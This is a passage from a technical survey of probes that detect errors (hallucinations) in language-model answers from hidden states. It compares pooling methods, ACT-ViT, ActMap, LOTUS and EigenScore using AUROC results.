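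A small neural network with 256 hidden units scores every token. For an answer of n tokens, HaMI averages the k highest scores, where k is one more than a tenth of n, rounded down. A six-token answer therefore uses one token and a 25-token answer uses three. Training minimises

1 − (top-k mean of a wrong answer) + (top-k mean of a right answer)

The highest-scoring tokens in a correct answer are its worst false alarms, so training lowers the scores that would cause the answer to be wrongly flagged when the maximum is used. A second loss term penalises the squared difference between the scores of neighbouring tokens, which discourages isolated spikes.

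The full version of HaMI also uses several sampled answers. Another language model groups the samples by meaning, and P is the share that agree with the answer being checked. HaMI then multiplies every hidden state by 1 + λP, with λ = 1 by default, before scoring it. Niu and colleagues call this an uncertainty weighting, although the weight is larger when more samples agree.

The tests of HaMI used answers generated by Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.3-70B. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD (based on Wikipedia passages), Natural Questions and the biomedical set BioASQ, with about 1,900 training examples and 400 test examples from each. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, Azaria and Mitchell's network applied to the last token reached an AUROC of 0.803. HaMI reached 0.826 without the sampled answers and 0.851 with them.

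An ablation gives a better estimate of how much choosing tokens helps. Niu and colleagues replaced the top-k rule with fixed positions on two datasets and two models. The top-k rule beat the last token by 0.007 to 0.030 (mean 0.018) and the first generated token by 0.038 to 0.059. The gains over the last token do not follow answer length closely, although Niu and colleagues argue that HaMI becomes more effective as answers get longer. The gains were 0.007 at an average of 10 tokens, 0.030 at 13.5, 0.012 at 15 and 0.022 at 17.5. With only 400 test questions, most of that variation could be noise.

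Weighting by perplexity provides part of the benefit of weighting by agreement among sampled answers, but without the sampling, because perplexity is computed from the token probabilities of the one answer already generated. In the same four settings, weighting by perplexity raised AUROC by an average of 0.013, compared with 0.033 for weighting by agreement.

### Maximum pooling by feature

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) examined why multiplying hidden states by a number should help. In a trained HaMI network, enlarging the hidden states lowers the score on average. Scores fall further for right answers than for wrong ones, because the samples agree more often on right answers and because the scores of right answers are more sensitive to the scaling. The weighting therefore works much like subtracting a separate agreement score from the probe's output.

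The weighting provably increases the average margin (how far scores lie on the correct side of zero) whenever the ratio of right to wrong answers exceeds 1/γ. Here γ is the average drop in score for right answers divided by the average drop for wrong ones. Meeting this condition is weak evidence of a higher AUROC, since lowering every score by the same amount can increase the average margin without changing the ranking. For the ranking, it matters more whether γ is greater than 1.

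Their alternative needs only one answer. A learned matrix W turns each hidden state into 256 features, and a ReLU function sets negative values to zero. The detector then keeps the largest value of each feature over all tokens and applies a linear probe to the result:

vⱼ = maxᵢ ReLU(Wⱼ·hᵢ), score = w·v

In 2014, Yoon Kim used this kind of pooling to classify sentences. Unlike a maximum over token scores, it can combine evidence from different tokens. One feature might take its value from a doubtful name and another from a doubtful date, and the final probe uses both.

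Fujikawa and Sato compared the methods on the same four datasets and three models, with up to 4,000 training questions per dataset. For every hidden-state method, they chose the layer from the same candidates by validation AUROC, so a better layer search cannot explain the differences. The table shows AUROC averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
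| Last-token probe | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 |
| HaMI, one answer | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| Mean of features | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| HaMI with sampled answers | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Maximum of features | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 |

Taking the maximum of each feature across tokens beat taking the mean in all 12 combinations, by an average of about 0.019. The two detectors had the same architecture and tuning budget, so this is one of the cleanest pooling comparisons available. Maximum pooling's gain over a last-token probe was 0.042 and 0.048 for the two smaller models, but 0.011 for the 70-billion-parameter model. On BioASQ with that model, Azaria and Mitchell's last-token network scored higher than maximum pooling, at 0.900 versus 0.884.

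HaMI looks weaker here than in its original paper. Without sampled answers, it did no better overall than the last-token probes and did worse than averaging in 11 of the 12 combinations. The two detectors were trained with different losses and settings, so the comparison does not prove that selecting the highest-scoring tokens is worse than averaging. The results do suggest that much of HaMI's performance comes from the sampled answers.

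Those samples make HaMI much slower. For Llama-3.1-8B, generating and scoring an answer took 0.41 seconds with maximum pooling and 13.73 seconds with the full version of HaMI, which had to generate four more answers and compare their meanings. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the times were 6.12 and 42.04 seconds. With maximum pooling, the detector doesn't have to store hidden states, because it can update the largest value of each feature as the model writes.

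Maximum pooling worked better after the network than before it. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of the raw hidden states and then applied the network, AUROC fell by 0.007 to 0.057, and maximum pooling did worse than the mean in nine of the 12 combinations. The individual dimensions of a hidden state often have no clear meaning by themselves, so their largest values can mix unrelated information. The order hardly affected the mean, because averaging commutes with the matrix multiplication and only the ReLU makes a difference.

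An ablation in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* is consistent with this, although it pooled across layers instead of tokens. Taking the maximum of each raw activation dimension across all layers of Llama-7B gave an AUROC of 0.774 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.820 for a linear probe on the last layer.

### Long answers

Most answers in these comparisons were short, averaging 6 to 35 tokens depending on the dataset and model. Fujikawa and Sato also used LongFact++, a dataset of factual answers with a median length of about 740 tokens, whose named entities had been checked by web search. They counted an answer as wrong if at least 10% of its checked entities were unsupported.

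| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's last-token network | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| HaMI, one answer | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| Mean of features | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of features | 0.783 | 0.739 |

Reading all the tokens matters far more here. The mean beats the last-token network by 0.10 to 0.11, while the choice between mean and maximum adds at most 0.024. Answer length cannot account for the gain from reading all the tokens, since length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.59. Sampled answers did not improve HaMI on this dataset.

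The simple model above predicts a much larger advantage for the maximum at this length. The labels probably explain the difference. An answer counts as wrong only when a large enough share of its entities lack support, so a typical wrong answer contains several errors spread through the text. A mean measures such a share well. If a single false entity made an answer wrong, the maximum might have a larger advantage.

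Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) also got good results with plain averaging in *Grounding Probes*, which tested it on answers based on a source text. They had a second language model read the source, the question and a finished response, then trained a logistic probe on the mean of that model's hidden states over the response tokens at a middle layer. The labels came from RAGTruth, where human annotators marked passages that the source did not support. On 2,700 test responses, AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 across four reading models.

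Probes can still overfit when tokens are averaged, because averaging does not shorten the vector. Even with 15,090 training responses, the probes scored 0.087 to 0.202 higher on their training data than on the test data. Reducing the averaged vector to 512 principal components cut that gap to between 0.009 and 0.013.

Rathmayr and colleagues then combined their probe with LettuceDetect, a detector that scores individual tokens and takes the highest score. LettuceDetect scored 0.864 and the best probe 0.894, but averaging the two with nearly equal weights raised the score to 0.924. The probe summarises the whole response, while LettuceDetect's score comes from the most suspicious token, which may be why they complement each other. The two detectors also use different language models, so the improvement can't be attributed to pooling alone.

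### Attention pooling, from answers to prompts

CH-Wang and colleagues introduced attention pooling for error probes in 2023, in the same study as their layer ensembles. Each of their probes learned a query vector to weight the tokens of the response. The query vector adds few parameters. With hidden states of 4,096 dimensions, a probe has 8,193 parameters instead of 4,097.

Learning the query vector is harder than the parameter count suggests. If s is the pooled score, changing q affects it at the rate

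∂s/∂q = Σᵢ αᵢ(sᵢ − s)hᵢ

When an answer is wrong, training therefore moves q toward tokens whose scores are above the pooled score. That helps only if w, which is being learned at the same time, already gives informative tokens higher scores. If all the token scores are equal, as they are when w starts at zero, q gets no training signal.

*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* applies the same formula to the tokens of the prompt, so that the probe can estimate the risk of an error before the answer begins. It also replaces the ordinary label, which records whether the model's most probable answer is wrong, with a soft label, which is the share of wrong answers among ten random samples. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" four times and "Canberra" six times, the ordinary label may be 0, but the soft label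 is 0.4. The error rate is a more sensible target for a probe that reads only the prompt. Sampling is needed only for training.

The study used SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. The prompts included a passage and the question. The table gives AUROC averaged over five models of up to nine billion parameters. Every probe used only the prompt.

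| Dataset | Mean pooling, ordinary labels | Attention pooling, ordinary labels | Attention pooling, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.629 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Natural Questions | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.729 |
| HotpotQA | 0.577 | 0.622 | 0.650 |

Switching from mean to attention pooling raised AUROC by 0.086 on average, and soft labels added another 0.027. The second gain is easier to interpret because only the labels change. The first may come partly from using a better layer, since the mean-pooling baseline reads the last layer and the attention probe usually worked best on middle layers. Attention should still do better on prompts with a long passage, because most of their tokens have little to do with the question and a plain mean weights them all equally.

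Two of the HotpotQA results are identical to four digits whether the probe was trained with ordinary or soft labels (0.7484 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.6329 for Gemma-4-E2B). Separately trained probes would rarely agree so closely, so these entries may be copying errors. Excluding them raises the average gain from soft labels on HotpotQA from 0.028 to 0.047, but leaves only three models.

Soft labels gave no consistent improvement when the probe read the finished answer, probably because the probe then has to judge that particular answer, and averaging over ten others blurs its label. Soft labels also did badly on MMLU-Pro, where the model only has to pick one of several options. For Qwen2.5-7B, they lowered AUROC from 0.744 to 0.570. Attention pooling was also unreliable on MMLU-Pro. With ordinary labels, it scored exactly 0.500 for Qwen2.5-3B, which suggests that training had failed, while mean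 pooling reached 0.639.

The paper's main text says that attention pooling loses its advantage on yes-or-no questions, but its results on BoolQ, a dataset of such questions, show gains of 0.02 to 0.22 over mean pooling on all four models. The paper also doesn't test soft labels with mean pooling, so we don't know whether the improvements from attention pooling and soft labels depend on each other.

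### Prompt Embedding Probes

One can change what information the language model gathers at the token position that the probe reads, instead of pooling the prompt's hidden states afterwards. Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few learned vectors into the model's input, as if they were extra tokens. The model processes them with the rest of the text, and a linear probe reads one hidden state as usual. Training adjusts the vectors and the probe but not the model's weights. With five vectors of 4,096 dimensions, the method has 24,577 trainable parameters.

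The inserted vectors can change which information attention moves to the reading position. They worked best at the beginning of the input in six of nine model-dataset combinations, and at the end in only one. This is expected because every later token can attend to a vector at the beginning.

The main experiments used three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, school mathematics and medical questions. The probe read activations at a position near the end of the generated answer.

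| Model | TriviaQA, linear | TriviaQA, PEP | GSM8K, linear | GSM8K, PEP | MedQA, linear | MedQA, PEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.514 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.776 | 0.839 | 0.700 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 | 0.868 | 0.704 | 0.783 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

The average gain is 0.064, and the 95% interval excludes zero in eight of the nine cases. Even with only the prompt, PEP beat the ordinary linear probe applied to the finished answer in eight of nine cases. This result is notable for early warning because PEP made its predictions before the model generated the answer.

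The linear-probe baseline may be weaker than it should be, though. Mrykhin and Malykh trained it with the default penalty (C = 1.0), which regularised too little in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The probe also got slightly worse on TriviaQA as the language model grew, possibly because it overfitted the longer hidden states. A stronger penalty would probably not close a gap of 0.113, but it could eliminate some of the smaller gains over the baseline.

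PEP also takes much longer to train than a linear probe on stored hidden states, because every update requires running the language model. One run with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA took about 85 minutes on an H200 GPU, and one with Qwen3-32B on GSM8K took about 27 hours. At deployment, PEP needs a separate pass through the model, because the inserted vectors change the hidden states of the tokens after them.

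### Do learned weights transfer?

PEP's advantage mostly disappeared on kinds of questions the probes had not been trained on. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Gemma-3-12B on two of the three datasets and tested them on the third. PEP raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.625 on TriviaQA and from 0.512 to 0.527 on MedQA, but lowered it from 0.568 to 0.516 on GSM8K. Apart from PEP's result on TriviaQA, neither method was much better than guessing.

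HaMI transferred better in its original study. Niu and colleagues trained it on one question dataset and tested it on the others, using Llama-3.1-8B. It beat Azaria and Mitchell's network by 7% to 9%, and its AUROC fell by at most 4.5% compared with training on the test dataset. The questions in these datasets all have short factual answers, so the datasets are more alike than trivia and mathematics are. The detector also used sampled answers, and the level of agreement between samples can help detect errors on a new dataset without any training. The result is therefore weak evidence that the learned choice of tokens transfers.

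The stacking experiment with Gemma-2B in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* allows a more direct comparison. It stacked probes that pooled 20 tokens by attention, and it also included CLAP, trained on the same 2,000 answers. The table gives the AUROC of CLAP and of the best single probe, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Probe | New TriviaQA questions | Questions about cities |
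|---|---|---|
| Attention over tokens | 0.777 (0.012) | 0.723 (0.044) |
| CLAP | 0.763 (0.003) | 0.790 (0.039) |

Attention over tokens was slightly better on questions from the training dataset and clearly worse on questions from the other dataset. The learned token weights may reflect where key words tend to appear in TriviaQA answers, which may not hold for other questions. But this result comes from one model and one pair of datasets, and CLAP scored only 0.574 on the same transfer with Llama-7B, so the 0.067 gap could easily be different with other models or datasets.

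Padding short answers to 20 tokens with zero vectors may also have hurt token attention. In the attention formula, a zero vector still adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum, so the weights depend on answer length unless the probe excludes the padding. The probe could then learn a pattern in answer length that is useful on TriviaQA but misleading on cities.

Work on safety classification also suggests caution about learning token weights from small datasets. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to predict whether a separate safety model would label a response unsafe. They described each token by its angles to 600 reference examples instead of its hidden state, so that a probe trained on one language model could work on another. Each of the two datasets had only 600 training examples, and unsafe responses were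 rare.

Mean pooling performed much better than attention pooling on both datasets, whether or not the probe was transferred to a new model. Giving more weight to the rare unsafe responses during training helped attention pooling substantially but did not help mean pooling overall. An attention probe has to learn from the unsafe responses which tokens to favour, so a shortage of them should hurt it more. Even with balanced classes and stronger regularisation, attention pooling still performed worse than mean pooling overall. On one dataset, it performed nearly as well as mean pooling on short responses but much worse on long ones, which contain more irrelevant tokens.

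Bakker and Louizos do not regard this as a general failure of attention pooling, because the two methods performed about equally well on ordinary hidden states. The angles may be a poor input for learning token weights. Still, equal performance on ordinary hidden states is no reason to prefer the more complicated rule when only a few hundred labelled responses are available.

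## Does reading all layers and tokens together pay off?

CLAP reads one token at many layers, while the pooling methods read many tokens at one layer. A detector that reads the whole activation tensor covers many tokens at many layers, so nobody has to choose a layer or token in advance. However, its input is very large, about three million numbers per answer even after some compression. ACT-ViT, the best-known detector of this type, beat a carefully chosen one-layer, one-token probe by about 0.03 AUROC on average. It is much less clear whether that gain came from combining layers with tokens.

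### How ACT-ViT works

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, treat the activation tensor as an image. Layers correspond to rows of pixels and tokens to columns, and the dimensions of each hidden state take the place of the red, green and blue values. ACT-ViT then applies a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes the patches as a sequence. For a 20-token answer from Mistral-7B, it works as follows:

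1. Collect the hidden state of every answer token after every layer, which gives a tensor of 32 × 20 × 4,096 numbers.
2. Pad the token axis with zeros to 100 positions, divide the layers into eight groups of four, and keep the largest value of each dimension within a group. Every answer now has the shape 8 × 100 × 4,096.
3. Multiply each of these 800 vectors by a learned matrix, called an adapter, that shortens it to 128 numbers, for example.
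4. Cut the grid into patches. A patch of four layer groups by two tokens contains eight vectors, and the grid contains 100 such patches. A shared linear layer turns each patch into one vector, and learned position vectors record where everything came from.
5. Run a transformer over the patches to get the probability that the answer is right.

Each language model has its own adapter, while all models share the patch layer and the transformer. Two models may represent the same information along different directions, and their hidden states can differ in length (those of Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions). If a linear map can align the hidden states, one detector can learn from the answers of several models. An adapter for Mistral has about 524,000 weights, 128 times as many as a linear probe.

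Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge that the second step may lose evidence. Maximum pooling of raw hidden states also did badly in Fujikawa and Sato's tests, although they pooled across tokens instead of layers.

### ACT-ViT's results

The experiments cover all 15 combinations of three instruction-tuned models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and five datasets. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, from HotpotQA with and without the supporting passages, and from a set about film roles. They also labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Each combination has 10,000 answers for training and validation and up to 10,000 for testing.

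The main baseline is strong. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained logistic probes at every layer and at six token positions (the first three and last three of the answer), with five regularisation strengths, and chose the best combination on validation data. The best layer and token position varied a lot between models. On the film questions, Mistral's best was layer 14 at the first token, and using that combination for Llama or Qwen lowered the score by about 0.07.

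The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Dataset | Best single probe | ACT-ViT, trained on one combination | ACT-ViT, trained on all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.801 | 0.843 | 0.849 |
| HotpotQA with passages | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.736 |
| Film roles | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.865 |
| TriviaQA | 0.827 | 0.862 | 0.870 |
| IMDB | 0.950 | 0.953 | 0.958 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.855 |

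The jointly trained version beat the single probe in 14 of the 15 combinations. Its scores had standard deviations of 0.0005 to 0.006 over three training runs, so random variation between runs can't explain the average gain.

ACT-ViT needs little computation once the hidden states are available. Scoring an answer takes about 10 microseconds, and joint training takes less than three hours on one L40 GPU. Training on a single combination takes 10 to 27 minutes, while the full search over linear probes takes two to six minutes. Storage is the larger burden, because the pooled tensors for all 150,000 training and validation answers would take up roughly 0.9 TB at two bytes per number.

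### The grid or the extra training data?

Replacing the single probe with an ACT-ViT trained on the same answers adds 0.019 on average, and training jointly on all 15 combinations adds another 0.011. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore comes without the extra data. The split varies greatly by dataset. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA without passages, most of the gain comes from replacing the probe, while on HotpotQA with passages, all of it comes from joint training.

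These experiments do not isolate the effect of reading all layers and tokens together, or of pooling data across models. ACT-ViT reads more layers and more tokens than the linear classifier, and it also replaces that classifier with a transformer. No version reads all tokens at one layer, or all layers at one token. Joint training adds other datasets and other language models at the same time. Training on all five datasets from a single model would have separated these two effects, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not report such a run.

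To test whether the transformer matters, the researchers gave the same pooled tensor, as one long vector, to an ordinary neural network. It averaged 0.792 when trained on one combination and 0.794 when trained on all 15, both well below the single probe's 0.825. If its first layer has 128 units, the network has more than 400 million weights to fit to 8,000 answers. ACT-ViT applies the same weights at every layer and token, which probably limits this overfitting. Reading the whole grid can evidently make detection worse if the detector is too flexible.

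A coarser grid keeps most of the benefit. For Qwen on HotpotQA, pooling the activations into a grid of four layer groups by 20 tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.86 after one minute of training. The standard grid reached 0.88 and the single probe 0.81.

Most of the grid's gain could come from reading all the tokens. ACT-ViT trained on one combination gained 0.042 on HotpotQA and 0.035 on TriviaQA. Fujikawa and Sato's maximum pooling, which read all the tokens but only one layer, gained about as much on their two smaller models. Choosing a better token might also work as well as using the grid. On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues' exact-answer probe scored slightly higher than the jointly trained ACT-ViT for Mistral and somewhat lower for Llama. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different answers and labels.

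### Smaller summaries of the same grid

*ActMap* compresses the tensor much further. It averages each hidden state down to 128 numbers, then uses 12 statistics to summarize how each number changes over the answer, such as its maximum, its last value and its mean in each quarter of the text. The result has 49,152 numbers, 67 times fewer than ACT-ViT's input. On 12 model-task pairs, *ActMap* averaged 0.825, and ACT-ViT averaged 0.823 even with its full published search over 24 settings. The tasks included news summaries of up to 384 tokens, where ACT-ViT came within 0.012 of *ActMap* on every model even though it used only the first 100 tokens.

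Further tests with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA suggest that the token axis adds little once a detector uses many layers. Keeping only the statistics for the end of the answer lowered AUROC from 0.886 to 0.879, and on the summaries the difference was 0.001. A plain logistic regression on the full map reached 0.877, so the vision transformer wasn't essential either. An average of the final layer alone scored 0.754. But that comparison exaggerates the value of extra layers, because the final layer is usually a poor choice and *ActMap* did not test a middle layer on its own.

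Sharma and colleagues compared their detector, LOTUS, with one that uses only the best single layer. For each of nine middle layers, LOTUS takes the maximum and two percentiles of each dimension over the tokens. It also takes the percentiles of the changes between layers. It compresses these summaries to 896 numbers and classifies them with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Over two models and two datasets, LOTUS had an average AUROC of 0.868, and the same kinds of summary from the best single layer had 0.867. The single-layer figure may be slightly too high if the best layer was chosen using the test results. Dividing each answer into two, four or eight segments to keep the order of the tokens never raised the AUROC by more than 0.004 and sometimes lowered it by 0.015.

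*ActMap* performs almost as well without most of the tokens, and LOTUS performs almost as well with only one of its nine layers. These findings are compatible because different layers and tokens share much of their information, so a detector that uses many layers or many tokens may already have most of the evidence it would get from combining both.

Sharma and colleagues also retrained ACT-ViT, and joint training made it worse. On TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP, a set of questions with passages, the joint version scored 0.022 to 0.051 lower than versions trained on one dataset. Both datasets are small, with 817 and 440 questions, so larger datasets could outweigh them in joint training. The benefit of joint training in the original study may therefore depend on having datasets of equal size.

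LOTUS beat ACT-ViT in six of eight comparisons. ACT-ViT won on TriviaQA with both models, by 0.011 and 0.031. TriviaQA was by far the largest dataset, with 99,600 answers per model, so these wins fit the idea that ACT-ViT needs many labels. Sharma and colleagues gave ACT-ViT only 20 token positions and one fixed set of training settings, so it might have done somewhat better with tuning.

### New datasets and new language models

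The original test on unseen datasets is easier than its name suggests. Bar-Shalom and colleagues held out one combination of model and dataset at a time and trained on the other 14, so a detector tested on Mistral's IMDB labels had already trained on Llama's and Qwen's IMDB labels. Without any labels from the held-out combination, ACT-ViT beat the best score based on output probabilities in 13 of 15 cases. Its largest lead was 0.37, for Mistral on IMDB, where the best probability-based score reached only 0.57.

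The ACT-ViT paper excluded linear probes from this comparison, arguing that they cannot be used on a dataset without training on it. But Bhandari and colleagues trained a probe on a model's other datasets and applied it unchanged to a new one. Including that baseline would have shown whether ACT-ViT transfers better than a simple probe.

To test transfer to a new language model, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained ACT-ViT on two of the models, then froze everything except a new adapter, which they trained separately on each of the third model's datasets. The average AUROC was 0.847, slightly higher than the 0.844 of an ACT-ViT trained from scratch on each combination. The shared part of the detector therefore works on a model it was not trained on, which is the best evidence that pooling data across models is useful. Training the adapter still requires labelled answers from the new model, but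 perhaps not many. In a related test on Mistral's HotpotQA answers, a pretrained ACT-ViT needed only 1,000 labelled answers to beat a single probe trained on 10,000.

Detectors fail when applied to a new model without adaptation. *ActMap* averaged 0.510 when trained on two models and applied to a third, although its maps have the same shape for every model. Sharma and colleagues adapted a detector without new error labels by having both models read the same answers and fitting a linear map from one model's LOTUS summaries to the other's. The transferred detector scored 0.018 to 0.060 below one trained on the new model's own labels. Without the linear map, it scored between 0.44 and 0.64.

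### Summarising tokens first and then layers

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, combine activations in two stages rather than processing all layers and tokens at once. They first reduce the tokens within each layer to one vector, then reduce the layer vectors to one, and apply a linear classifier to the result. They tried three methods for both reductions: plain pooling, a small scoring gate, and multi-head self-attention, which mixes information across the vectors before pooling.

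The gate is attention pooling, except that it scores each vector x with tanh(q·x) instead of q·x, where q is the learned query vector. Because tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, no weight can be more than e², or about 7.4, times another. A single token in a 100-token text can therefore get at most 7% of the total weight, and one of the 29 layers that the gate combines in Llama-3.2-3B can get at most 21%. This makes the gate closer to an uneven average than to a selection of one token or layer. When Meyoyan and Del Corro examined its weights, they found that no layer dominated and concluded that the evidence is spread across depth. But the limit on the weights would produce some of that spread even if one layer held all the evidence.

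Two of their five tasks involve detecting toxic or harmful user prompts (ToxicChat and WildGuardMix), and the other three involve classifying the sentiment or emotion of a text, so none concerns a model's own errors. Their data include IMDB, but their probe predicts whether a review is positive, whereas ACT-ViT predicts whether the language model has labelled the review wrongly.

The table gives results with Llama-3.2-3B, as F1 for the two safety tasks and accuracy for the others.

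| Reader | Added parameters | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | IMDB | SST-2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | about 3,000 or more | 0.735 | 0.828 | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.692 |
| Scoring gate | about 100,000 | 0.805 | 0.860 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.846 |
| Self-attention | about 35 million | 0.845 | 0.886 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.877 |

Learned weights help on every task, and they help most on the six-way emotion task. SentriLlama is the closest comparison to a single-layer baseline. It cuts the same language model off at a selected layer and trains a classifier there. It scored slightly higher than self-attention on IMDB (0.958) and SST-2 (0.959) but lower on Emotion (0.822). The safety tasks have no such comparison, so their results don't show whether using several layers works better than using one.

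The readers are also fast enough to run alongside the language model. Processing a prompt and producing one token took 26 milliseconds without a reader, 31 with the gate and 40 with self-attention. Running a separate safety model first raised the total to between 88 and 123 milliseconds.

### Five probes on SQuAD v2

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage reader and four other probes on detecting errors in a model's own answers. Llama-2-7B answered questions from SQuAD v2, which pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage that may not contain the answer. The researchers stored the hidden states of all 32 layers for 96 token positions, padding short answers with zeros, which takes about 25 MB per answer. They report 15,000 examples, but the 10,500 for training and development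 and the 5,000 for testing add up to 15,500.

A second language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, made the labels used to train the probes. It read the passage, the question and the answer, and judged whether the passage fully supported the answer. The dataset also contains labels from simpler rules, which accept an answer if it contains a reference answer or is close to one in meaning. For an unanswerable question, they accept only a refusal to answer. No human annotators checked either set of labels, so the probes may have learned some of Mistral's mistakes.

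The five probes use the grid in different ways. The table gives the AUROC of each in five-fold cross-validation, on the test set and on 10,000 examples from the training data.

| Probe | How it reads the grid | Cross-validation | Test | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Averages all layers and tokens, then applies a small neural network | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.953 |
| M1 | Averages the tokens in each layer, scores each layer and adds the scores | 0.800 | 0.807 | 0.866 |
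| M2 | Runs one transformer over all 3,072 layer-token positions | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.926 |
| M3 | Runs a transformer over the tokens in each layer, then another over the layers | 0.849 | 0.858 | 0.895 |
| M4 | Combines the layers at each token by attention, then runs a transformer over the tokens | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.919 |

The three transformers clearly beat the two averaging probes. M2 and M3 perform about equally well, since each leads in one of the two evaluations. M3 reads the grid in the same order as Meyoyan and Del Corro's reader, so its results are some evidence that their design also works for detecting errors.

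Salehmohamed and colleagues did not include a tuned single-layer linear probe, so their study can't show that reading the grid beats reading one well-chosen layer. M0 is a poor substitute because it mixes weak early layers with useful later ones. It also overfits badly, with an AUROC 0.209 lower on the test set than on the training data, compared with a gap of 0.038 for M3. M0's classifier has the smallest input of the five, so input size alone doesn't determine how much a probe overfits. Stronger regularisation might have brought M0's performance closer to that of the transformers.

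The unanswerable questions may also make the task easier. If Llama-2 usually gives an answer even when the passage contains none, a probe can score well by picking out the unanswerable questions, without detecting anything wrong in the answers. Separate scores for answerable questions would show how much this matters, but the paper reports only combined scores.

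## What do covariance and eigenvalue scores measure?

The probes in the earlier sections use labelled examples to learn which hidden states accompany errors. A covariance score measures how far apart several hidden states are, and computing it requires no labels. This is useful if a model's answers to the same question vary more when it hasn't learned the answer. EigenScore measures this spread across several sampled answers to one question. SIVR and EigenTrack measure spread within a single answer, but they need labels to train a classifier on the result.

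### How EigenScore works

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compute the score in four steps:

1. Sample K answers to the question. The default is K = 10, with a temperature of 0.5 (the temperature controls how random the choice of each token is).
2. Take one embedding from each answer, namely the hidden state of its last token in the middle layer.
3. Subtract from each embedding the mean of its own coordinates, then compute the inner product of every pair of embeddings. The results form a K × K matrix Σ.
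4. Add α = 0.001 to every diagonal entry, find the K eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_K, and average their logarithms.

The score is therefore

E = (log λ₁ + … + log λ_K) / K = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI)

The two forms are equal because a matrix's determinant is the product of its eigenvalues. A high score means the answers vary and an error is more likely.

Without α, the determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the K centred embeddings. For two embeddings, the box is a parallelogram, whose area is large when they point in different directions and zero when they coincide. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so α keeps the score finite when the model repeats itself.

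Take K = 2 and suppose that both embeddings have variance 1. The diagonal entries of Σ are then 1, and the off-diagonal entry is the correlation ρ between the embeddings. The eigenvalues after regularisation are 1 + ρ + α and 1 − ρ + α. If ρ is 0.95, they are 1.951 and 0.051, which gives

E = ½(log 1.951 + log 0.051) = ½(0.668 − 2.976) = −1.15

If ρ is 0.2, the eigenvalues are 1.201 and 0.801 and the score is −0.02, so the more varied pair scores higher. The table also includes a pair of identical answers and a larger α.

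| Correlation | Score with α = 0.001 | Score with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | −3.11 | −0.78 |
| 0.95 | −1.15 | −0.59 |
| 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

With α = 0.001, the score rises by 1.95 when the embeddings go from identical to nearly identical, but by only 1.13 when they go from nearly identical to nearly unrelated. With α = 0.1, the second change raises the score more than the first. The small α that Chen and colleagues chose therefore makes EigenScore very sensitive to whether the answers differ at all, but less sensitive to how much they differ.

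### The link to Gaussian entropy

Chen and colleagues justify the logarithm of the determinant by a link to entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with covariance matrix C has the differential entropy

½ log det C + (d/2)(1 + log 2π)

so a larger determinant means more uncertainty. C is a d × d matrix and Σ is only K × K, but this hardly matters. If A is the matrix whose columns are the K centred embeddings, then det(AAᵀ + αI) equals det(AᵀA + αI) times α^(d−K), which is the same constant for every question.

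The centring is a bigger departure. An ordinary covariance subtracts the average of the K answers from each one, so ten identical answers would have no spread. Chen and colleagues subtract only the mean of each embedding's own coordinates, which keeps what the answers share. In one of their examples with ten identical answers, this shared part produces an eigenvalue of 5.24. That eigenvalue affects only one of the ten logarithms, so it probably does little harm, but the score is not quite an entropy even if the embeddings are Gaussian. Ten points in 4,096 dimensions are far too few to check whether the embeddings are Gaussian.

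### Different meanings or different wordings?

Chen and colleagues list every eigenvalue in their published examples for LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions, so readers can check what drives the score. The scores in the table use base-10 logarithms, which does not affect the ranking.

| Question | Sampled answers | Distinct strings | EigenScore | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
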